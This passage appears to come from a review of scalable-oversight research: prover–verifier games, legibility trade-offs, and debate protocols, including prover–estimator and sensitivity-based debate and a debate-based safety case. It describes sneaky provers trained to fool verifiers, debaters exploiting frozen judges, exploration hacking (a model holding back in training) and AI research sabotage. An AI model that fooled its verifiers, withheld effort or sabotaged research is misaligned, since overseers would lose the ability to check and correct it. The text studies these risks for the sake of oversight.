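The two roles also share weights, so the model that writes the helpful solutions is trained to write deceptive ones too. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this sharing explains why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. Hammond and Adam-Day are concerned that all such games, by training a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, could produce models that manipulate people.

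### A reward that puts convincingness first

The reward that worked best is called signed relative convincingness. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. The researchers subtract the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score to get a centred score V′. The reward is then:

- V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution suits the role
- −V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution does not suit the role
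- −1 if V′ is zero or below, whether or not the solution suits the role

Suppose the verifier gives three solutions scores of 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting their average, 1, gives centred scores of 1, 0 and −1. The table shows the reward a helpful prover would receive at each score.

| Verifier score | Centred score | Reward if correct | Reward if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
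| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

For the sneaky prover, the last two columns swap. A correct solution helps the helpful prover only if the verifier scores it higher than the rest of the batch. A correct solution with a low score can earn less than a wrong one. If the centred scores are 0.2, 0 and −0.2, a wrong solution with the highest score earns −0.2, while a correct one with the lowest earns −1. This breaks the theorem's first rule, that a solution suited to the role should always earn more.

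The researchers also tried a reward that follows both rules, which they call correctness-gated convincingness. A solution that suits the role earns its verifier score, and any other earns a fixed −2, which is lower than practically any verifier score. In the example, correct helpful solutions would earn 2, 1 and 0, and incorrect ones would all earn −2.

This reward fits the theory better but worked less well in training. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but was slow to make them convincing. The number of steps it needed to fool the verifier did not rise consistently from round to round, though it should have if the verifier was becoming more robust.

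Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles settled into different styles. A verifier could then reject solutions in the sneaky style without checking the mathematics, and it would learn little that helps against a sneaky prover that adopts the helpful style. Anil and colleagues froze their verifiers because of the same problem of "tells". Putting convincingness first keeps the sneaky prover close to what the verifier accepts, so its wrong solutions look more like right ones and make better training examples.

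To check this, they trained a very small classifier to tell the roles apart and measured how often it ranked a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one. A result of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With signed relative convincingness, the result came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. With the correctness-gated reward, the roles remained easy to separate throughout training.

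The pattern fits the explanation that style was the cause, but doesn't prove it. The researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for signed relative convincingness and reused it for the other reward. Training with that other reward might also have needed more rounds.

A third reward scheme had no roles and rewarded the prover only with the verifier's score, much as RLHF usually optimises a model directly against a reward model's score. The researchers let the prover exploit the verifier until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then trained a new verifier on balanced samples from the whole run. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit, so repeatedly training new verifiers helps even without a sneaky role. However, in a pilot study whose design they considered flawed, the researchers found no clear evidence that this made solutions easier for people to judge.

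### How weak should the verifier be?

Kirchner and colleagues measured the verifier's size as the ratio of the computing power used in its initial training to that used in the prover's. Training went much the same way at ratios from a thousandth to about a sixtieth. At one ten-thousandth, it became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. On the problem about Shawna's father, one of these provers repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful concepts" and "useful notations", then gave the answer as 385 dollars.

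When the verifier was the same size as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow, and the verifier stopped becoming more robust from round to round.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest a reason for each failure. A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, so the prover learns to produce nonsense that scores well. If the models are very similar, the sneaky prover may be able to predict the verifier's mistakes. The poor legibility at equal size may also follow from the definition of checkability, because a strong verifier can work out the answer itself, so the prover gains little from explaining it clearly.

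The results don't establish a general best ratio, because the researchers studied only one set of easy problems and could not rule out poorly chosen training settings. How much help a verifier needs presumably depends on both the task's difficulty and the gap between the models, so a ratio that works for school arithmetic may fail on research mathematics.

### How the game differs from debate

The biggest practical difference is that prover–verifier training needs an answer key, whereas a debate with a frozen judge needs only the judge's verdict. Each round of prover–verifier training uses the key first to label solutions for the verifier and then to check whether the prover's solution is right or wrong as its role requires. Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single dataset and did not test whether the verifier's skill or the prover's clear style carries over to other kinds of problem.

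In return, the game keeps correcting the verifier. A debater can exploit a frozen judge's weakness for the rest of training unless its opponent learns to expose it. In the prover–verifier game, the answer key shows that the exploit led to a wrong answer, and the next verifier learns to reject it. But comparing answers with the key can't detect bad reasoning that leads to the right answer, so the game doesn't correct a verifier that accepts such reasoning.

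Kirchner and colleagues consider the game closer to consultancy than to debate because the verifier never sees both sides at once. The verifier must find each error itself, which is harder on long solutions but gives the helpful prover a reason to make every step easy to check. In debate, the model can instead rely on a later turn to answer objections. Prover–verifier training also produces a verifier that developers can run on new solutions without holding a debate.

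In complexity theory, debate is much more powerful than the single-message game of Anil and colleagues. Hammond and Adam-Day match the single-message game to the class NP and debate to PSPACE. But they also match a game with one prover and many rounds of questions to PSPACE, so in theory a verifier that can ask questions doesn't need a second prover to gain this power.

They compared these designs by training GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the verifier, which judged whether programs met their specifications. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Every design made the verifier somewhat more accurate than training it alone. The verifier gained most, about 11%, from the two designs in which it could question provers that weren't opposing each other. Debate helped less, partly because the training method worsened the verifier's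 initial tendency to reject too many programs. A modified method largely fixed this, and debate then left particularly few programs that the verifier misjudged every time. It also made the verifier trained alone much more accurate, so the comparison depends heavily on the training method and gives no clear ranking of debate and prover–verifier games.

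## What prover–verifier training did to accuracy and legibility

Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that people could check, but they used the small verifier in place of people during training. To test how well this worked, they asked contractors to judge solutions from different stages of training.

### Correct answers that people could not follow

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained the prover without a verifier, rewarding it only for correct final answers, not for clear writing. It became very good at grade-school mathematics, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though most still reached the correct answer.

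In the main human study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

The contractors could reliably tell whether the starting model's solutions were correct. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the model trained on correctness alone, making nearly twice as many errors according to OpenAI. The decline was largest on questions that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

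Some of those errors may have been reasonable judgments. The researchers asked contractors whether the whole solution was valid, but classed solutions as correct or incorrect by their final answers. A contractor who rejected an incomprehensible solution with the right answer was therefore probably counted as mistaken. Such a rejection would still reflect a failure of legibility, but a less dangerous one than accepting a wrong answer.

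### Verifiers that took longer to fool

Over successive rounds of the prover–verifier game, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. This alone doesn't show that the verifier improved, because the sneaky and helpful provers shared weights and may have held each other back. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers that had only the sneaky role, using each of their three reward schemes.

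Larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, after the first round no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until the fifth round. These tests measure how much training an attacker needs. An attacker with more training or a different method might still succeed, and Kirchner and colleagues called their attacks "far from complete".

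In another test, each verifier scored equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Later verifiers more often gave the top score to a right solution. Since half the solutions were always wrong, the gain can't have come simply from the prover getting better at mathematics.

### Subtler errors, and a flawed pilot study

The sneaky prover's early errors were crude. In one published example, John spends 45 minutes on his first exam and twice as long on his second, and the three exams take three hours in total. The sneaky solution adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33.

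A later example has one error in an otherwise sensible solution. Tom and Jerry need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs 50 dollars and covers 400 square feet. The solution gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and has each person pay 100 dollars instead of 75. When GPT-4 rated short portions of the sneaky solutions, the average portion became more valid over the rounds, but the worst portion still contained an obvious flaw.

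Kirchner and colleagues also report in their abstract that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as training went on. This result comes only from an earlier pilot study, which they describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors judged the rounds in order over about a month, with a minute for each solution. Practice should have improved their judgments in later rounds, so it can't explain the decline, but fatigue might.

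The same pilot is the only source of human judgments on provers trained against a verifier of their own size. In it, provers rewarded only for convincing the verifier brought people no clear benefit. Because the pilot had so few people and such a weak design, we can't tell from it whether making solutions legible to people requires a sneaky role.

### What people gained from the helpful prover

The stronger human evidence concerns the helpful prover. From round to round, its answers became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, its solutions were correct much more often than the starting model's and about as legible. Since legibility rose across rounds but ended near where it started, the trend suggests that early rounds made the solutions harder to judge and later rounds reversed this.

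A simpler explanation is that the helpful prover had drifted less from its original style than the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, but they knew of no principled way to choose that point. A fairer comparison would match the two models on accuracy and then test whose solutions people can check more easily.

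The trend across rounds is some evidence against this explanation. Every round started from the same prover weights, and later rounds generally lasted longer. If extra training alone made solutions less legible, later rounds should have produced worse solutions, but they produced better ones.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. Kim and Lee put it at 20 percentage points, with about 60% accuracy for the prover–verifier game and 80% for correctness-only training. According to OpenAI, the game raised accuracy half as much as correctness-only training did. Together, these figures imply that the starting model was right about 40% of the time.

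Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their measurement overstated how much accuracy is lost by training for legibility. Their prover had to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier would read, so pressure to write clearly also restricted how it could reason. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to rewrite the result for readers. This would also avoid putting pressure on the first model's reasoning, because they feared such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions.

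Kim and Lee built such a system in 2026. They trained a "solver" for correctness, froze it, and then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer and gets a higher reward when the verifier scores the explanation as more convincing. In its sneaky role, it is given the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones in both kinds of translation. Kim and Lee proved that the equilibria of the ideal game are exactly the cases where the translator is faithful and its explanations are checkable.

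They tested this on grade-school mathematics, using Llama-2-7B as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. Both models were small and already old by 2026. The results on 1,024 test problems were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Trained solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

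The translator lost almost no accuracy, as expected, because its prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to repeat it, which it did 99.8% of the time. This confirms that separating solving from translating can avoid the loss of accuracy, but it gives little evidence about whether the explanations became easier to check.

The 22.3% is also a poor estimate of the legibility tax because Kim and Lee changed the reinforcement learning method, the verifier's loss and the prompts, and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. Their helpful prover also could not reason before writing its solution, which they acknowledged could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

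Kim and Lee did no human tests, but they published sample outputs and observed that the translations became shorter and more structured. In one example, a library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many the next, and the problem is to find the total. The final faithful translation works out 42 and 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The final sneaky translation contains the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. A reader has to do the addition to know which answer is right, so the shorter explanation isn't clearly easier to check.

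The reward also does little to expose the solver's mistakes. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation loses 2 points if it scores below its group's average. If it scores above average, it loses points equal to the number of standard deviations it is above the average, which is at most about 1.7 in a group of four. The translator therefore does better by making a wrong answer at least slightly more convincing than average. The verifier may learn to catch such explanations, but human readers would not have had that training.

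### Does rewriting help readers catch errors?

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether written explanations help readers, in this case three language models, tell right answers from wrong ones. Their measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that were easy and hard to judge without an explanation, so random guessing scores 0.5.

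The researchers asked another model to rewrite solutions in a structured, professional or simplified style without changing the answer. On grade-school mathematics, every style lowered the score for all three models whose solutions they tested, by 0.015 to 0.080. Another method, which compared each solution with alternative solutions to the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, raised the score by 0.027 to 0.083. New information about possible errors helped readers, but tidier writing alone made errors harder to catch.

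This gives reason for caution about the translator idea but doesn't test it directly. Kim and Lee trained their translator against a verifier, whereas Zhu and colleagues only prompted a model to rewrite. A translator that made a solver's hidden steps explicit would also give readers new information.

People find rewritten reasoning easier to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed 100 participants different versions of the reasoning behind answers to questions about short texts. Participants rated the original reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, 3.46 out of 5 for comprehensibility and summaries of it 4.55. They also found the original much more demanding. But the study did not test whether participants could find mistakes, and the results of Zhu and colleagues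 show why ease of reading is a poor measure of that ability.

### More accurate models, less legible reasoning?

Newer reasoning models provide a broader test of the claim that training for correct answers makes solutions harder to check. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) examined about 84,000 reasoning traces (the working a model writes before its answer) from 12 open models. They gave weaker models progressively longer portions of each trace and recorded how often the weaker models then reached the right answer.

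More accurate models tended to leave less useful traces, but the correlation was modest (−0.39) and there were large exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked 11th for the usefulness of its traces, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first. A model can evidently be accurate without writing opaque reasoning. The comparison can't isolate the effect of training for correctness, because the models differed in many other ways.

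In mathematics, the measure was a good guide to checkability, as weak models that had to flag wrong solutions gave fewer false alarms on traces that scored highly for usefulness. On graduate-level science questions, this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of the traces. They suggested that weak models lacked the facts needed to check the science, which clear reasoning would not supply. This is a reason to doubt that legibility learned on school mathematics would carry over to every subject.

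Zhu and colleagues tracked two smaller models through training and found that large gains in accuracy barely changed how well readers could judge the answers. In one of the models, Tulu 3.1, errors became harder to spot after DPO. Before DPO, readers who had accepted a wrong answer without an explanation correctly rejected it 71.7% of the time once they read the explanation. After DPO, they did so 60.2% of the time. Because the drop came from training on preferences rather than correctness, it supports the general worry about persuasive errors more than the specific 2024 finding.

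*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the legibility tax isn't inevitable. Lee and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and for partial solutions that a smaller model could complete. Their Qwen model scored 77.0% on a set of competition problems and 92.0% on grade-school problems, compared with 76.2% and 89.4% for training on correctness alone. On the competition problems, however, a Llama model fell from 50.0% to 45.0%. The experiment used no sneaky prover and no human readers, and a solution that is easy to continue isn't necessarily easy to check.

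### Provers trained against stronger verifiers

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, applied a learned verifier to olympiad proofs. Many olympiad problems have no final answer to check against a key. Mathematicians therefore scored a first batch of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier learned to predict these scores and list the flaws it found. Its score then became the main reward for a model that wrote proofs.

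A verifier trained only to match scores can get full reward for scoring a bad proof correctly, even if it invents the flaw it reports. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

The model writing the proof also had to assess its own work. The proof's score made up 76% of the model's reward, and the honesty of its self-assessment made up the other 24%. The model could therefore receive a reward of 0.24 for a proof that scored zero if it correctly explained what was wrong with it, but nothing if it called the proof perfect.

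As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and checked the flaws it reported. If enough reports passed this check, they gave the proof the lowest score those reports supported. If no run found a real flaw, they counted the proof as correct. They sent unclear cases to experts or left them out. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

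The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition, as graded by mathematicians. This is strong evidence that a prover can improve against a learned verifier without an answer key for every problem, though the process began with expert grades. It also complicates the 2024 finding that a verifier as large as the prover stopped improving. Here the prover started from the verifier's weights, so the two were the same size. This verifier could reason at length and check a proof many times, whereas the 2024 verifier gave a single score.

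The experiment does not test the rest of the 2024 claims. It had no sneaky prover, and no small verifier to encourage simple explanations. The mathematicians graded whether the proofs were right, not how quickly or reliably other people could check them. *Mathematics in the age of AI* suggests that producing a correct proof and making it easy to check are different achievements. The 2026 paper calls AI tools' record at explaining proofs "decidedly mixed" and notes that many AI proofs submitted to a database of open problems still had no expert to vouch for them.

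Later work supports training verifiers on deliberately flawed solutions. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) found that 20 leading models still did not match expert graders, but training on adversarial proofs brought models' grades closer to those of experts. Running a verifier repeatedly also remains useful, since a single check can easily miss a subtle error. The system in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if it passes all eight independent checks.

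### From a small verifier to a hurried reader

In 2024, researchers found that training a prover to write for a small verifier model kept its solutions legible to people. This was surprising because a prover can satisfy a verifier by learning habits that mean nothing to anyone else, as happened when the verifier was too small. With a suitable verifier, people could judge the prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, even though the researchers collected no human ratings of clarity during training.

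Like the verifier, the contractors had little time and no tools, and had to judge a solution in one reading. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of model readers with 19 students suggests that such similarities matter. The students and the models agreed moderately well when both read an explanation. When they saw only the answer and the models could not reason before replying, agreement was close to chance, because the students were much better at working out the problem. A small model may therefore be better at predicting what a hurried person will miss than what a careful person will.

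The contractors could also have solved the school problems with more time. In Zhu and colleagues' study, students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one, so the explanations did not clearly help them on problems they could already handle. Nobody has shown that prover–verifier training helps people on problems beyond their ability.

The main study also did not test whether people could resist deception, because the wrong solutions it showed them were the helpful prover's unintentional mistakes. The only evidence on deliberate errors comes from the flawed pilot, where people became worse at spotting them as the sneaky prover improved. If that result holds up, the similarity between small verifiers and people is also a risk, because a model that learns to fool the verifier also learns something about fooling people, who are not trained on each new trick as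 the verifier can be.

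## Debate rules designed from theory, and an attempt to train on them

A prover–verifier game uses an answer key to correct its grader. Debate theorists have no key, so they look for rules under which a debater does best by giving the right answer. Formally, the proposer must answer correctly in every equilibrium of the game. Training under such rules should produce correct answers if it reaches an equilibrium.

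The proofs treat human judgment as a black box that answers one small question at a time. The aim is to settle a long argument with few such questions, while the honest debater uses no more computing power than a real model could have.

### Writing out the whole argument

Under the 2018 rules, the judge needed to do little work, but the honest debater might have needed an impossible amount of computation. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed rules that are efficient for both, which they called doubly-efficient debate. The proposer writes out its entire argument step by step, the critic names one step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

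People often disagree about a step, so another version of the rules uses probabilities. Suppose the proposer is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and has been told to leave out studies with clear flaws. When it drops a study, it must state how likely a human rater is to call that study flawed, say 75%. If the critic objects, raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

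Under these rules, an honest proposer wins at least three times in five when its claim is true, and a proposer with a false claim wins at most two times in five against an honest critic. Repeating the debate widens the gap. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

The result also requires that small changes in the raters' probabilities not change the probability of the conclusion much. If a shift of one percentage point in the raters' probabilities can move the probability of the conclusion by at most K points, the number of human judgments needed grows with K². That number doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but with the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 implies about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The result is therefore best read as a description of how the number of judgments grows rather than as a practical procedure.

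The more serious limitation is that the proposer must write an argument that people could check in full, given enough patience. Conclusions that can be supported this way are roughly the ones Barnes and Christiano had said a judge could trust anyway. A model that writes software would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The original proposal was attractive because the debaters could skip most of this work and expand only the disputed branch of the argument.

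### Pricing the subclaims

Bringing back that shortcut also brings back obfuscated arguments, in which a debater splits a false claim into parts so that nobody can find the false one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, dealt with this by changing the opponent's job. The opponent, now called the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each part is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

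1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the main claim.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks the subclaim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and that subclaim becomes the new main claim.
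5. After the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

In this zero-sum game, the prover earns a reward when the estimator's probabilities are wrong in the direction the prover bet on, either because they contradict each other from one round to the next or because the person disagrees with them. The reward is proportional to the size of the error, and the prover loses a proportional amount if it bets in the wrong direction. Later rounds count for more. The prover also gets a small opening reward if the estimator agrees with its answer.

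Suppose the prover defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. A critic who had to name the false subclaim would guess wrong nine times out of ten. The estimator can instead give the main claim a probability of 0 and say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, each with equal probability. Each subclaim is then 90% likely to be true, which is consistent with a probability of 0 for the main claim.

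The prover now picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low. If the subclaim is true, the prover gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If it is false, the prover loses 0.9. On average it earns 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and betting that 90% is too high also averages zero. The prover therefore gains nothing on average from the flaw, even though nobody found it.

This works only if the prover can't locate the flaw either. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language summary of the protocol, Irving said that the estimator has to have the same knowledge as the prover, for instance because both are copies of one model. A stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

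### Why true arguments must be stable

The argument's stability under small changes in the probabilities matters when the prover is telling the truth, although it wasn't needed to defeat the hidden flaw. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but a dishonest estimator gives the same numbers as before. The prover bets that 90% is too low and always wins, but gains only 0.1. The estimator was off by 100 percentage points on the main claim but is penalized for an error of only 10.

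That deters the estimator from lying only if the rewards grow by a large enough factor, ρ, each round. With one round of splitting, an estimator that honestly agrees with the prover loses the opening reward of 1/ρ². If ρ is 2, it loses 0.25 by being honest but only 0.1 by lying, so lying is better for it. If ρ is 10, the loss from honesty falls to 0.01 while the loss from lying is still 0.1, so it does better to be honest.

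The right value of ρ depends on how fragile the argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the conclusion drawn from them is wrong with probability at most ρε. For a chain of steps that must all hold, ρ equals the number of steps. If the claim is instead that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do, at least a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. In that case ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

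Developers could set ρ very high to allow fragile arguments, but the prover's reward for a correct answer is only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of splitting. For a ten-step chain split three times, the reward is one ten-thousandth, which would be very hard to detect amid other variation in training. If they set ρ lower, the prover loses when it makes a fragile argument, even a true one, because the estimator can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety.

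Barnes, who had described the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, praised the mathematics in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary but thought the result should not change many minds about the problem. She had originally asked how to accept long, fragile honest arguments without also accepting dishonest ones, and she did not think the protocol solved her examples. The protocol works badly for proofs in which every step must be correct. Irving agreed that the problem remained open in practice. One suggestion in the paper is to require computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use this form of debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

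### What the equilibrium guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the prover answers a fraction greater than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in any approximate equilibrium in which it commits first, provided that it can correctly answer every subclaim it raises and nearly always has a stable way to split the question. (In the prover–verifier game, the verifier should commit first.) If such ways of splitting questions don't exist, the prover's average reward falls below a known threshold, so developers can see that training has not succeeded. To imitate the prover committing first, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover.

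However, the proof shows only that a good estimator exists. It builds one by gradient descent, but each step uses the true answers to the subclaims, which could take exponential computation to find. Training would have to find this estimator another way. The estimator is also efficient only when there are few subclaims per round, because the bound on its size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

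Even the theorem needed repair. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in how the earlier version had defined stability.

### Auditing a random subclaim

Brown-Cohen and three researchers who worked on that revision then simplified the game. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the proposer splits a claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim, and the two repeat the process on it until a person judges the last subclaim.

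Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If the proposer says 50 do, the critic objects because a single mistake would reverse the result. If the proposer says 66 do, at least 17 of those must be wrong for the claim to be false. In that case, a critic that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error, even if it knows nothing about the papers. For more complicated arguments, the critic calculates the best sampling probabilities by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

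The condition is the same as before, since Li and colleagues showed that stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a known mathematical measure. The guarantee is stronger than in prover–estimator debate, where the estimator's best strategy depends on what the prover does and the result holds only on average over many questions. Here, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does, and the result holds for each question. Li and colleagues expect the stronger guarantee to make training more stable, though they ran no experiments.

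Catching a wrong answer reliably takes many debates. A proposer that gives a wrong answer loses a single debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d, which is 1 in 64 for ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels of splitting. At that rate, about 293 debates, each ending in one human judgment, would catch a wrong answer with 99% probability. That is far fewer judgments than checking all 970,299 claims at the bottom of a tree that splits into 99 parts three times. But the reward is weak for training, because if a win is worth 1, a right answer might earn only 0.016 more per debate than a wrong one.

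Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do fundamentally better on such an argument. To do so, theorists would have to assume more about how people judge.

The critic in this protocol could be a short program that samples subclaims. A critic that could see the flaw would do better by going straight to it, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that. The protocol therefore solves hidden flaws partly by no longer relying on the opponent's intelligence, which was the main reason for having a debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) also moves away from debate, using a single prover instead of two debaters. This works if, for example, the computation still gives the right result when a small share of the human answers are wrong.

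### What a safety case needs from training

A good equilibrium is only one part of an argument that a trained model is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out the rest in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research, and the danger is that the model sabotages the work, for example by faking results. The model works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and returns a paper, and then the company resets the data centre.

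The argument has four main claims: the model has learned to play the debate game well, playing well means answering correctly most of the time, the error rate stays low during use, and the remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster. To support them, training would have to meet these conditions:

- **It reaches an approximate global equilibrium.** Flattening rewards can show that training has settled somewhere. The evidence that it can find the right place in a reasonable time is weak, and comes from games simple enough to write out as a table.
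- **The model does not hold back.** A model might avoid trying a strategy that would earn more, so that training never reinforces it. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues knew of no reliable way to rule it out.
- **The rules reward correct answers.** Obfuscated arguments must not win, and enough of the questions must have stable arguments.
- **The human judgments are good enough.** Random mistakes should average out, but systematic ones would teach the model the wrong thing.
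- **Training continues during use.** Debates on the model's answers and actions keep correcting it as its tasks change.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody could make this argument convincingly with current techniques. The argument also applies only where a small number of errors can't do great harm. Within that limit, they cautiously assume that any error the judge misses could be part of a coordinated attempt at sabotage. The newer protocol by Li and colleagues would strengthen the claim about the rules, but it would not help show that a model had not held back.

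*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for mostly justifying a finished system. In industries such as aviation or nuclear power, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism seems to apply less to this sketch than to most, because the sketch starts with how developers train the model and continues into its use. But the sketch examines only one danger, research sabotage, in detail.

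### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used reinforcement learning to train models for prover–estimator debate. The debates used questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset, and the main claim in each debate was that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator both started as Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and were then trained separately.

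The judge, called the oracle, was a much stronger model than the debaters, either GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0. It checked the final subclaim several times and took a majority vote. This reverses the usual problem, in which the judge is weaker than the debaters.

Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. Supervised training updated the estimator at every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). An estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0. GRPO updated the prover only every fifth iteration, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behavior. This schedule follows the theorists' advice, but it gave the prover at most 20 updates.

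Neither player clearly learned anything. The estimator's Brier score kept fluctuating, and its accuracy hovered near 60%. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. Its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how much its behavior had changed, stayed almost flat. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama gave similar results. The largest run took four days for 120 iterations.

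A sample debate from the 3B run shows why. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the story. According to Guan and Hou, the oracle's verdict on the last subclaim also determined the labels for the claims above it. If the subclaims were unrelated to those claims, many of the labels must have been close to random, and no estimator could have learned much from them.

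Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the players converged to degenerate strategies, exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into uninformative play. The measurements fit the second description better. The prover barely changed, so it can't have learned to exploit the estimator. The estimator assigned 50% to everything, which is uninformative, but it looks more like a model that can't do the task than one that has found an equilibrium. Guan and Hou also report no final answer accuracy and no scores for the two baselines they describe, direct answering and ordinary debate.

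### Was it the size of the models?

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and "not merely due to insufficient scale". They say that the incentives may be right at equilibrium but that gradient-based training doesn't reach it. However, the first limitations they list are model scale and computing power, and they take the estimator's uncertainty as a sign that the task needs more advanced models.

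The experiments can't support the stronger claim that model size doesn't explain the failure to improve. Guan and Hou tested only three sizes, between 1 and 8 billion parameters, all tiny beside the leading models of 2026. The 8-billion-parameter Llama that Arnesen and colleagues trained could hardly refute an opponent, even after fine-tuning on thousands of speeches. Guan and Hou gave their models the harder task of breaking claims into logical parts, with no such preparation. To rule out size as the explanation, they would have needed a model that could already split claims sensibly and estimate their probabilities fairly well, but still failed to improve with training.

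Factors other than size could also explain the result. Training ran for only twenty updates, the labels were noisy, and the estimator trained on a calibration score instead of the zero-sum reward in the theorem. The experiment also did not test the protocol's main purpose, because the debates were shallow and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw.

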